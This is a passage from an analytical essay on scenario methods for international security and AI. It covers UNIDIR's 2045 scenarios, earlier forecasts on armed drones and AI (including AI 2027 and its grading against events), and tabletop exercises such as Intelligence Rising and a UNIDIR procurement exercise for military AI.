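- They agree new rules for emerging technologies, or they do not.
- They refrain from turning those technologies into weapons, or they weaponise them.

There are eight possible combinations (2 × 2 × 2). The scores below are invented, but use UNIDIR's scale.

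| Combination | Cooperation and rules | Cooperation and weapons | Rules and weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, new rules, no weapons | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Together, new rules, weapons | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Together, no rules, no weapons | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Together, no rules, weapons | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Alone, new rules, no weapons | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Alone, new rules, weapons | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.3 |
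| Alone, no rules, no weapons | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Alone, no rules, weapons | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |

States that insist on acting alone are unlikely to negotiate new rules together, so that pair scores 1. If a single 1 rules out a combination, the fifth and sixth rows drop out and six remain. A stricter group might also reject any combination containing a 2, which would leave only three: the best world, the worst one, and one in which states cooperate on other matters but arm themselves with new technology.

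Seeve and Vilkkumaa call this kind of rule exclusive, because one bad pair is enough to rule out the whole combination. The alternative is a compensating rule, under which good pairs can make up for a bad one. If the group keeps only the combinations that average more than 3, it drops the third, fifth and sixth rows and keeps the other five.

The choice of rule matters more as the number of factors grows. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, so lowering one pair's score from 5 to 1 reduces the average by only about 0.02, and a scenario that contains a plain contradiction can still pass. Under an exclusive rule, one low score out of 190 can eliminate an interesting scenario.

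In the small example, scoring twelve pairs is more work than reading eight combinations. UNIDIR's 20 factors had 76 projections in total as printed, which makes about 2,700 pairs to score but roughly 287 billion combinations. No group could read that many, so UNIDIR used software.

### Five worlds

The five scenarios differ widely in how far states control new technology.

| Scenario | The world in 2045 | Innovation | Rules and weapons |
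|---|---|---|---|
| Paradise Lost | States fight frequent, intense wars, and most governments are authoritarian | A few countries innovate, and elites benefit | No new rules, and states weaponise new technologies |
| War and Peace | Two blocs avoid fighting each other directly but wage proxy wars | Innovation has stalled | No new rules, and states weaponise new technologies |
| Waiting for Godot | Companies have overtaken states in influence, and most violence is within countries | A few countries innovate and keep most of the benefits | No new rules, but hardly any further weaponisation |
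| Fragmented Fault Lines | Several blocs distrust one another, but most countries are stable and democratic | Some blocs gain much more than others | New rules, but states still build weapons with the technologies |
| A Modern Utopia | States cooperate, and conflict is rare and local | Everyone benefits | New rules, and states refrain from weaponising the technologies |

The team added details that the scoring could not have produced, such as a financial crash in 2032, a pandemic called COVID-35 and a Doomsday Clock at ten seconds to midnight. These details make the stories easier to imagine, but can also make them seem more probable than they are.

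UNIDIR gave the scenarios no probabilities, but it asked workshop participants what they expected. The study's main report, also titled *International Security in 2045* (Grand-Clément, 2023), describes a questionnaire that 34 of them completed before seeing the scenarios. They rated how similar each projection was to the present, to the future they expected and to the future they wanted. A Modern Utopia scored 95 per cent for similarity to the future they wanted and 23 per cent for similarity to the one they expected. War and Peace came closest to their expectations, at 70 per cent, but Waiting for Godot and Fragmented Fault Lines were only a few points behind. The percentages measure resemblance, not probability. About six in ten respondents worked for the UN, and none represented an African state.

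### From stories to threats and pathways

Between April and June 2023, UNIDIR held five workshops in which more than 60 diplomats, UN staff, academics and people from companies and civil society discussed the scenarios. They considered how stable each world was and what in it would threaten arms control. Many saw Waiting for Godot as a stage before something worse, perhaps Paradise Lost. Participants feared that someone in Paradise Lost might use weapons of mass destruction to end the constant fighting. They did not expect A Modern Utopia to last either, because people who had forgotten the horrors of war might stop working to prevent it.

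The team identified 18 threats from these discussions and grouped them under seven themes. It then interviewed 22 people to test and refine possible responses, which it called pathways for action. Waiting for Godot shows how discussion led to a threat and then to pathways. Participants worried about a world run by companies, since international institutions were made by states for states. The resulting threat was the tension between the roles of companies and states. One of the pathways is to bring companies and other outsiders into arms control talks. Grand-Clément notes that companies lead the development of AI but did not attend the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, although academics and civil society groups did.

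Two of the 18 threats are about technology itself: how to regulate it without stifling useful innovation, and who controls access to it. The pathways for these include regular horizon scans, clear criteria for when a technology deserves formal discussion among states, and better export controls. Most of the other threats are familiar UN problems, such as deadlock under consensus rules, an unrepresentative Security Council and a lack of trust.

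UNIDIR offers the 67 pathways as ideas for states and others to discuss and develop, and says explicitly that they are not recommendations. Grand-Clément suggests turning some into recommendations only after comparing the effort each would take with its likely benefit, which nobody had done. Many pathways also need several parties to act together, and if states tried a number of them at once, it would be hard to tell which had worked. Politics may also have influenced the decision not to recommend them. One suggestion is to remove the Security Council veto on certain topics, and a UN institute can report such an idea far more easily than recommend it.

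It is harder to say what the scenarios contributed. Grand-Clément argues that without them, participants might have kept focusing on current issues and missed some of the threats. But she also reports that many of the same threats appear in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief the Secretary-General published in 2023 after a different process. She takes the overlap as a sign that these are core problems, but participants could also have brought their usual concerns to every scenario. A sixth workshop on the same question, without scenarios, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

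### Who sits in the group

Thirteen of the 22 experts came from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes Canada and Australia. Four came from Asia and the Pacific, three from Eastern Europe, one from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one from Africa, which has 54 of the UN's 193 member states. The team chose people for their knowledge of global policy, not necessarily to represent regions.

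This matters because experts' judgements about whether two outcomes are consistent depend partly on their experience. One of the 20 factors was commitment to a "rules-based order", and Grand-Clément notes that states disagree about which rules that means. An expert from a country under Western sanctions might not think that such an order goes naturally with friendly relations between states.

In step 5 the team generally used the score that most experts had given instead of an average, which made it hard for a minority to affect the result. In Grand-Clément's example, one of eight experts enters a 5, five enter a 4 and two enter a 2. The result is a 4, and the two who saw a partial inconsistency have no effect on it. Eight of the 15 core members came from the Western group, enough for a majority if they all agreed.

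In her reflections on the project, Grand-Clément calls a diversity of views in the group critical, including diversity of region, gender, seniority and expertise. She considers 15 core members sufficient but thinks 20 would have been manageable, and advises organisers to keep the same people throughout. Equal weighting and anonymous scores gave some protection against dominant individuals, but could not add views that nobody in the group held.

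### Which factors survive

Several factors that matter for weapons were not shortlisted as separate factors, including weapons governance, access to nuclear weapons technology, and technological convergence, which the Advisory Board's members later worried about most. The factor on the governance and weaponisation of technology, which clearly separates the five worlds, was originally about outer space. The team broadened it late in the process, after workshop participants found it too specific.

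The team also adjusted the shortlist by hand. The software's ranking surprised some experts, and energy and health might have been under-represented because the group mostly studied security. The team merged similar factors, which made room for some that had scored lower. This was probably sensible, but the 20 factors therefore reflect the team's judgement as well as the scores.

Recent events also influenced the list. Grand-Clément suggests that healthcare may have made the list because the pandemic was just ending, and the metaverse, then a fashionable idea for a shared virtual world, because it had just seen a burst of progress. She recommends that organisers watch for this effect and recruit people with varied expertise to reduce it.

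The same caution applies to AI, which none of the five stories mentions by name, although the experts were working in the months after ChatGPT's release. Four of the five projections for their innovation factor concern who benefits, and in the fifth, technological progress has levelled off. None describes progress much faster than today's, whereas the OECD's scenarios for 2030 include acceleration. UNIDIR's scenarios will be of little help to a diplomat who wants to prepare for human-level AI in the 2030s.

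### Whether scoring removes the surprises

*How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?* (Postma and Liebl, 2005) objects that demanding consistency can exclude paradoxical developments, in which a trend and its opposite occur together. In one of many historical examples, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers in 1972, then spent years adding warheads to the missiles they had. An expert asked beforehand whether arms control was consistent with a growing arsenal might well have scored the pair 2. Postma and Liebl propose writing some deliberately inconsistent scenarios.

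UNIDIR's results partly answer this objection. Its scenario Waiting for Godot has no new rules and hardly any new weapons, while Fragmented Fault Lines has both. The stricter rule in the small example would have removed every combination of either kind. Experts who score pairs never see the whole combination, so the software can put together a world that none of them would have written. Seeve and Vilkkumaa make a similar point, on the condition that organisers encourage the experts to consider unusual relationships.

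Other surprises were excluded before the scoring began, because the team's instructions for writing projections called for creative thinking but ruled out "wildcards or improbable developments". Ruling these out meant judging likelihood, which the study officially did not do. The exclusion is especially risky for emerging technologies, because a sudden breakthrough is one of the things officials most need to prepare for.

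The clustering left out other projections, including a world with a single dominant power, which appears in none of the five stories. Seeve and Vilkkumaa designed a method to prevent such gaps and used it with Finland's emergency supply agency. It searches for the smallest number of consistent combinations that together include every projection at least once. No UNIDIR factor had more than five projections, so five scenarios might have been enough to cover them all, though some scenarios would probably have been less consistent.

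Grand-Clément expects that different experts would produce different scenarios from the same material. She published the factors and projections partly so that others could try, and their attempts would be the best test of how much the result depends on who took part. A new group would have to write its own projections for the rules-based order, because the published ones duplicate those for relations between states.

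## Scenarios compared with what later happened

UNIDIR's five worlds are set in 2045 and cannot be checked yet, but three other exercises are old enough to check at least in part. One described armed drones up to 2025. The other two are about AI, and some of their assumptions and dates can already be compared with events. Scenarios that were not offered as predictions cannot be faulted for failing to happen, but readers can still ask whether the set included anything close to what did happen, and whether following the writers' advice would have left someone better prepared. Where the writers gave dates and numbers, readers can also measure the error.

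### Two futures for armed drones

In 2014 and 2015, seven young professionals in the Global Governance Futures programme wrote two scenarios for armed drones and other unmanned weapons. *The Future of Weaponized Unmanned Systems* (Asano, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2015) calls them "potential histories, not predictions". The group listed about 40 factors, kept the 15 that seemed most important and uncertain, and gave each at least two possible outcomes. Like UNIDIR, it used software to find consistent combinations of outcomes, then chose two and wrote a history leading up to each.

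In the first scenario, a "fractured world", China and Japan quarrel over islands in the East China Sea where oil has been found. In April 2020 a Chinese armed drone loses contact in a thunderstorm and takes the shortest route home, through Japanese-controlled airspace. A Japanese pilot shoots it down, and the two countries come close to war before India, Australia and South Korea mediate. Meanwhile, the United States and the European Union are fighting a terrorist army of 100,000 with DefenseNet, a network of armed drones that uses machine learning to find targets and sometimes misidentifies them. In 2025 India leads a statement of intent to limit such weapons. The Americans and Europeans reject it, arguing that it "empowers the terrorists".

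In the second scenario, "new world order", a run of hijackings frightens all the major powers. Pirates hijack a Chinese underwater drone and use it to attack an oil rig in October 2016, and militants capture a Russian drone four months later. In May 2017 a small commercial drone carrying explosives hits the French Socialist Party's headquarters. In September 2018 the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba steers an American drone into the US embassy in Islamabad, killing 19 people. Ten states accept a two-year moratorium on fully autonomous weapons in August 2020. In June 2024 they sign a treaty that bans these weapons and provides for inspections, and it takes effect in December 2025.

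Seven of the 15 factors are definite enough to compare with the record.

| Factor | Fractured world | New world order | Record to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons technology | No human in control | Humans supervise | People piloted most drones, and software sometimes guided the final approach |
| Terrorism | Gains influence | Loses influence | Islamic State lost its territory by 2019, but its branches remained active |
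| Hijacking | Attackers keep pace with protection | Protection pulls ahead | Jamming and countermeasures kept pace with each other in Ukraine |
| Rules | No enforceable treaty | Enforceable treaties | No treaty |
| Distribution | Uneven among major powers | Even among major powers | Smaller states and armed groups had them too |
| Foreign policy | States act alone | States seek consensus | Closer to the first |
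| Commercial technology | Unconstrained | Constrained | Some controls, but armies bought civilian parts in bulk |

Four others, such as the power of "rogue leaders", are too vague to mark. The last four don't distinguish the scenarios because they have the same outcome in both: defence budgets, the cost of war, the political effect of casualties and accidents, and whether states can enforce rules. The table also conflicts with the stories in places. In the table, humans are no longer in control in the first scenario, but in the story DefenseNet needs a person's authorisation to attack.

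### What the drone scenarios missed

The first scenario was right about the law. At the end of 2025, states were still discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and had not agreed on a treaty. The scenario's airspace crisis also escalated in much the same way as a real one between different countries, from the loss of one drone to the brink of war. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and the two governments disagreed about whose airspace it had been in. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off.

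Neither scenario includes the largest development of the decade, the mass use of cheap drones in wars between states. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to great effect against Armenian forces in 2020. By 2025, Russia and Ukraine were each making millions of drones, many of them small quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars. In June of that year, Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to hit long-range bombers on their airfields. Armed groups also used drones without needing to hijack an American one. By 2017, Islamic State fighters in Iraq were dropping small bombs from drones they had bought in shops.

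Asano and colleagues noticed small drones, as the Paris attack shows, and warned about cheap commercial supplies, but they treated the drones mainly as a tool for terrorists. Their distribution factor only let weapons spread evenly or unevenly "among major powers", so the software could hardly produce a war in which smaller states fought with cheap drones. The treaty's ten-member council has no seat for Turkey, Iran or Ukraine.

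The group's membership may explain part of this. The programme recruited from Germany, China, Japan, India and the United States, and four of those five countries have leading roles in the first scenario. Ukraine appears in neither scenario, although Russia had annexed Crimea and fighting had begun in eastern Ukraine before the programme's first session in June 2014. The group could have included a long war between neighbours without knowing which ones, though it would be unfair to expect it to have predicted the invasion of 2022.

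The advice has a mixed record. Asano and colleagues recommended banning fully autonomous weapons, but a ban would have changed little in Ukraine because people flew most of the drones. They also urged officials to distinguish small drones that deliver groceries from large ones that carry missiles. That distinction failed when soldiers attached grenades to small drones, though their longer list of criteria included how easily someone could turn a drone into a weapon.

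Their technical advice was better. They called for research into drones that rely less on satellite navigation and resist interference, and jamming did become one of the main defences in Ukraine. Both armies responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and with software that keeps a drone on its target after the pilot loses the signal. In the second scenario, interference with drones persuades states to ban autonomy, but in Ukraine it gave armies a reason to add more of it.

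### The British scenarios for AI in 2030

The British government's AI scenarios describe 2030, which is still four years away, but officials have already had to rewrite them. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, prepared the first set for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and consulted more than 50 experts for an initial paper that October. The fuller version, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025.

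The officials began with five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it and how far countries cooperate. Combining a high and a low extreme for each gave 32 scenarios. They discarded the implausible ones, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative among the remaining 13. The table gives each scenario's scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high), with its nearest equivalent in the 2026 rewrite.

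| Scenario from 2023 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Nearest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Take-Off (merged) |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Transformation Economy |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Take-Off |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Slow Burn |

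In the first scenario, people misuse powerful open-source models, and accidents add to the damage. In the second, technology companies automate office work and face a public backlash. In the third, the "Wild West", criminals and authoritarian states run many moderately capable systems. In the fourth, the "Knife's Edge", one system is so general that nobody can test it fully. In the last, progress is slow and investors put their money elsewhere.

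AI has advanced faster than the AI Disappoints scenario assumed. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In March 2024 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, succeeding roughly half the time. By February 2026 they could do the same with tasks that take a person 12 hours, 180 times as long. These tasks are tidier than most work, but investment and use also rose steeply. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. Officials concluded that AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint" and replaced the scenario with Slow Burn, in which progress slows only after 2028. Even in Slow Burn, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity.

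In 2023, officials also assumed that narrow systems, each built for a particular kind of task, would disrupt the workforce. In the equivalent 2026 scenario, general-purpose AI can instead automate most of what a remote worker does.

The scores don't fully show this change because the 2026 scale is relative to the present. Officials lowered the "Wild West" scenario's capability from 3 to 1 when they turned it into Open Frontier, but a 1 on the new scale means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026.

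The first set of scenarios has held up so far, except for its lowest level of capability. None of the scenarios scored above 3 for cooperation, and the Government Office for Science now describes international governance as increasingly fragmented. But the officials wrote that the real future would probably contain elements of all five scenarios, which makes the set very hard to disprove. The extremes are the easiest to test, because an outcome outside them would show that the range was too narrow.

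Officials also deliberately left any largely favourable future out of the first set of scenarios, because they wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. A department preparing for rapid growth and safe AI had no scenario to test its plans against until 2026, when officials added Augmented Growth, in which AI creates many new jobs and allied countries share safety standards.

The safest recommendations were to reduce bias in AI, teach people to use it and strengthen international collaboration. These would help in almost any future, so they are unlikely to be wrong, but they do little to help a minister choose between priorities. Collaboration has also proved hard to achieve. At the 2025 AI summit, the British government, like the United States, declined to sign the joint declaration.

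### AI 2027, a single story with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) took nearly the opposite approach. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster. They published one detailed story in April 2025 and wrote that "our goal is predictive accuracy". They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and discarded it and started again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story centers on a fictional American company, OpenBrain.

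- In mid-2025, AI agents that shop and fill in spreadsheets are unreliable and few people use them. Coding agents are better, and score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults.
- In late 2025, OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and trains a model, Agent-1, that is especially good at helping with AI research. Its rivals are three to nine months behind.
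- In early 2026, AI assistance makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster.
- In mid-2026, China starts to nationalise its AI research and gathers computing power at a nuclear power plant.
- In late 2026, the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, share prices have risen 30 per cent in a year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.
- In 2027, China steals OpenBrain's next model in February, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

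The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

A story like this is almost certain to contain at least one false claim. If it made 20 independent claims, each 80 per cent likely, the chance of all 20 coming true would be about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰). Marking each claim separately is therefore fairer.

The title "AI 2027" also caused a misunderstanding, because it reads as a confident prediction of the date. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median dates were later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, give every other year less, and put most of the remaining probability on the 2030s. That would make 2027 the most likely year, but leave an 80 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives in another year or not at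 all.

### How the authors marked 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story with events. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been relative to the story, and they put the overall pace at about 65% of the story's. If that pace continued, an event set in January 2027, 21 months after the story's publication, would take about 32 months and happen in December 2027.

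| Prediction | Story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The story predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise 13 points from 72 per cent, but they rose only 2.5. Other forecasters did no better. Survey respondents expected 88 per cent by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81. They also guessed only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue, whereas the story's figure for OpenAI was close. Such comparisons are more informative than a score alone because they help separate an unusual insight from a guess that everyone was making.

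The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Taking the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they consider less central. That is reasonable, but they chose the weights, the predictions and the grades themselves.

They judged most of the story's descriptive claims to be on pace. Some of these claims were easy to get right, and they admit that a passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. Using a single pace also assumes that events follow the story's order, only faster or slower. It cannot reflect a mistake about who is competing with whom, such as the size of OpenBrain's lead.

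The grading stops at the end of 2025, but the Government Office for Science's evidence from June 2026 allows a few more comparisons. In the story, the US Defense Department quietly begins contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026, whereas American AI companies had already signed military contracts in 2025. The Government Office for Science lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as separate Chinese developers, with no sign of a merged national project, though it considers them public-private partnerships in effect. It also finds that hiring has slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and those exposed to AI, but that there is limited robust evidence that AI is the cause. The slowdown fits the direction of the story's prediction, but the story's term, "turmoil", is too vague to grade.

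### Objections to the model

The date for automated coding rested partly on a statistical model, and in June 2025 a pseudonymous critic published a long analysis of its faults. One was that, in some of the model's runs, the choice of curve largely decides the date and measurements of what AI can do now hardly matter. In these runs, each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than its predecessor, all the doublings together take no more than 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1), however many there are. Within just over four years, AI would therefore be able to complete tasks of any length, whether it started with tasks of one minute or one hour.

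The argument for such a curve is that longer tasks may not need many new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, while going from an hour to a day may require learning to plan. This is plausible, but the early data could not show whether it was true. Other commentators said that the model simply turned its makers' beliefs into equations and would persuade only people who already shared them.

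The AI 2027 team had discussed the criticism privately with the critic and accepted some of it. They also found that a graph they had shared did not show the model's real output. The forecast's grade depends on which path is used, because METR's measurements for 2025 were at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path but only 0.66 times that of the path on the faulty graph. The team released a new model in December 2025. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that the method still had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what length of task would amount to automated coding, and disagreement about the curve could lead to vastly different dates. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

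### The forecasts return to 2027

During 2025, after publishing the story, the authors came to expect slower progress. When they graded the story in February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the team's dates slightly earlier again.

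The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the first milestone soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

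Their main reason was a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the story on this measure. In February, AI's contribution to research had been one of the areas where they graded reality as behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025.

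In the update, the team also admits that its model failed. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. The team then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and in these the median date for AI that can replace the best researchers was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of recent progress gave July or September 2027, and one based on AI company staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The results are fairly close, but much of the evidence comes from one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were near 1.3, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

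In principle anyone can check the November forecasts, but the first will be hard to settle. Its milestone is reached when an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI, and outsiders cannot easily observe that preference. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland and colleagues are calling for an industry-wide pause, and if companies agree to one, events in 2027 will not show whether the forecast was right.

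## Games and tabletop exercises

Whoever writes a scenario decides what everyone in it does. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for instance, chose the moves of both the American and the Chinese governments in *AI 2027*. In a game, different people make those decisions. They have different goals, often know only part of the situation, and may do something the organisers had not thought of. Armies have played such games for two centuries. As Brammer, Vora and colleagues recount in *Science 2030*, Baron von Reisswitz and his son developed one in the early 1800s to teach strategy to the Prussian General Staff.

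In a wargame, opposing teams usually move against each other. A tabletop exercise is a guided role-play in which participants respond to an unfolding fictional event, often all on the same side. The two overlap, and organisers build both from much the same parts:

1. They settle the purpose. Training ministers for a crisis calls for a different design from looking for gaps in the law.
2. They give each participant a role, with aims, powers and sometimes private information.
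3. They describe the opening situation in a short briefing.
4. They introduce new events at set times, which practitioners call injects, so that the group has to reconsider.
5. They set a deadline for the group's decisions.
6. They settle what those decisions lead to. Some games have written rules and dice, and others leave it to an umpire. In larger games a team called the white cell does this, and also plays anyone who is missing from the table, such as journalists or foreign governments.
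7. They hold a closing discussion, in which participants step out of their roles and explain their choices.

### One turn of an invented exercise

Suppose a government wants to know whether it could cope if someone used AI to disrupt its shipping. Five people play the transport minister, the head of the navy, the manager of the largest port, a marine insurer and the company whose AI system assigns ships to berths. The port normally handles 60 ships a day. The turn takes 40 minutes and represents three days.

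The facilitator begins by reporting that ships are arriving to find their berths occupied. The AI company cannot tell whether its system is faulty or under attack. Ten minutes later, the facilitator announces that fake radio messages in the cloned voices of real harbour pilots are sending captains to the wrong anchorages, and that two tankers have nearly collided. The insurer receives a private note saying that head office wants to suspend cover by the evening.

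The minister tells the port manager to switch the system off and assign berths by hand. The manager refuses, because the port is private and its contract makes whoever switches the system off liable for the delays. Nobody at the table knows whether the minister can give that order. With five minutes left, the minister declares an emergency, and the navy offers officers to direct traffic.

Under the umpire's rules, staff working by hand can handle 20 ships a day. The queue therefore grows by 40 ships a day, and the next turn starts with 120 ships waiting, including one carrying insulin.

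The exercise raised a useful question for the government's lawyers about who can order a private port to switch off its software. It provides no evidence about how likely such an attack is, because the organisers wrote the attack into the script. They also chose how many ships staff could handle by hand, which produced the queue. If staff could handle 50 a day, only 30 ships would be waiting, and the minister's decision would look much better.

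### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-play about competition between states and AI companies. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) described an early version in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, having tried it at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 people each. According to the game's project page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, and each round represents two years. There are five versions, including a board game for teaching and a free-form role-play for large groups.

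*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 patterns that facilitators saw recur across 43 games over four years. Races to build more capable AI destabilised the simulated world, and the interests of companies were hard to reconcile with those of governments. Players often reached international agreements but found them difficult to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of AI development. The facilitators concluded that cooperation between states was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

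The facilitators had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so their account of these patterns relies largely on memory for the other 26. They were also describing games they had run themselves, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge could bias the account. A facilitator who expects a race may choose events that encourage one, and may more readily remember the games in which one happened.

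The designers also made AI progress faster than they thought realistic, so that players would meet very advanced systems within the four-hour session. This was sensible, but it made falling behind more harmful and racing more attractive, so how often players raced is weak evidence of how often real governments would. The ways particular agreements failed are more useful evidence. If a team broke a treaty because nobody could inspect its data centres, negotiators could learn from that even if it happened only once.

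More than 250 people from governments, technology companies and think tanks had played Intelligence Rising by the time Brammer and colleagues wrote about it. Google DeepMind has since worked with its designers on Science 2030, a game about how AI may affect science. Brammer and colleagues argue that games suit subjects in which many parties have to work together despite different incentives and timelines, as funders, academics and companies do in research. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), the notice for a session in June 2026, presents Science 2030 as a way to test plans for the next five years of AI in science.

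### Buying military AI in two months

UNIDIR used a tabletop exercise to ask officials which safeguards they would insist on when buying military AI. It ran the exercise in 2025 at five regional consultations, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. State delegations and selected people from outside government attended. The consultations preceded the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

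Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, explains the design. A fictional conflict is escalating, and participants play officials who have two months to buy three systems:

- electronic warfare equipment that uses AI to disrupt an enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals;
- a swarm of uncrewed stealth vehicles that find their own way and track illicit goods;
- decision-support software that advises commanders, including on the use of force.

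UNIDIR offered ten measures that a buyer could demand. Four were checks on the system: regular legal reviews, regular performance reviews, independent third-party audits, and digital forensics tools for investigating incidents. Two would give the buyer control, one over maintenance and one over decommissioning. The other four would require the supplier to give access to training data and test records before deployment, take responsibility for reliability, disclose vulnerabilities found after the sale, and keep a "backdoor" to monitor the system in use. Each participant voted for three measures per system, and the groups then discussed the results. The table shows the measure that got the largest share of each region's votes.

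| Region | Electronic warfare | Swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Information before deployment (20.7%) | Reliability (22.7%) | Reliability (20.9%) |
| Asia-Pacific | Performance reviews and reliability (18.9% each) | Reliability (23.9%) | Disclosure of vulnerabilities (20.0%) |
| Europe and North America | Legal reviews (23.3%) | Reliability (18.8%) | Digital forensics (19.4%) |
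| Latin America and the Caribbean | Reliability (29.2%) | Legal reviews (25.0%) | Legal reviews (18.5%) |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Information before deployment and digital forensics (18.2% each) | Reliability (22.7%) | Legal reviews (17.6%) |

Afina gives shares rather than counts so that readers can compare regions with different numbers of participants, but the decimals in those shares are possible only with certain vote totals. For electronic warfare, the smallest possible totals are 135 votes in Africa, 95 in Asia-Pacific, 66 in West Asia and the Middle East, 30 in Europe and North America, and 24 in Latin America and the Caribbean. With three votes per participant, those totals would mean about 45 people in Africa but only ten in Europe and North America and eight in Latin America and the Caribbean, where one vote moves a result by about four percentage points. The European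 and North American figures for decision support add up to 93.4 per cent, so at least one of them must be wrong. Afina rightly warns that the votes do not represent regional positions.

UNIDIR concluded that priorities depend on what a system does. Participants emphasised upkeep and reliability for electronic warfare, performance and reliability for the swarm, and legal review and information for decision support. The evidence is strongest for legal review of decision-support software, which received 16 to 19 per cent in every region. For electronic warfare, legal review ranged from 3 to 23 per cent across regions.

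Some of Afina's other generalisations are too broad. Afina writes that maintenance, reliability and information before deployment together received a substantial share of the electronic warfare votes in every region. In Europe and North America they received 23.3 per cent, less than the 30 per cent that three measures out of ten would get if people voted at random. Afina also describes support for third-party audits of electronic warfare equipment as low everywhere, but audits received 13.3 per cent in Europe and North America, the same share as reliability. That is only four votes, so there is little evidence for either description.

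UNIDIR concludes that states see assurance as a portfolio of measures, largely because participants spread their votes widely, but the voting rule may also explain that spread. If everyone had to pick three different measures, no measure could receive more than a third of the votes. Reliability's 29.2 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean probably means that seven of the eight people chose it.

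Many participants wanted suppliers to hand over maintenance completely, but in the discussions most of them said their countries lacked the staff and skills to maintain such advanced systems, a problem the votes could not show. In West Asia and the Middle East, some participants linked the wish for control to the large share of research done by government agencies there. But African participants gave maintenance at least as large a share of their votes for all three systems, so other reasons probably also matter, such as a fear of depending on foreign suppliers.

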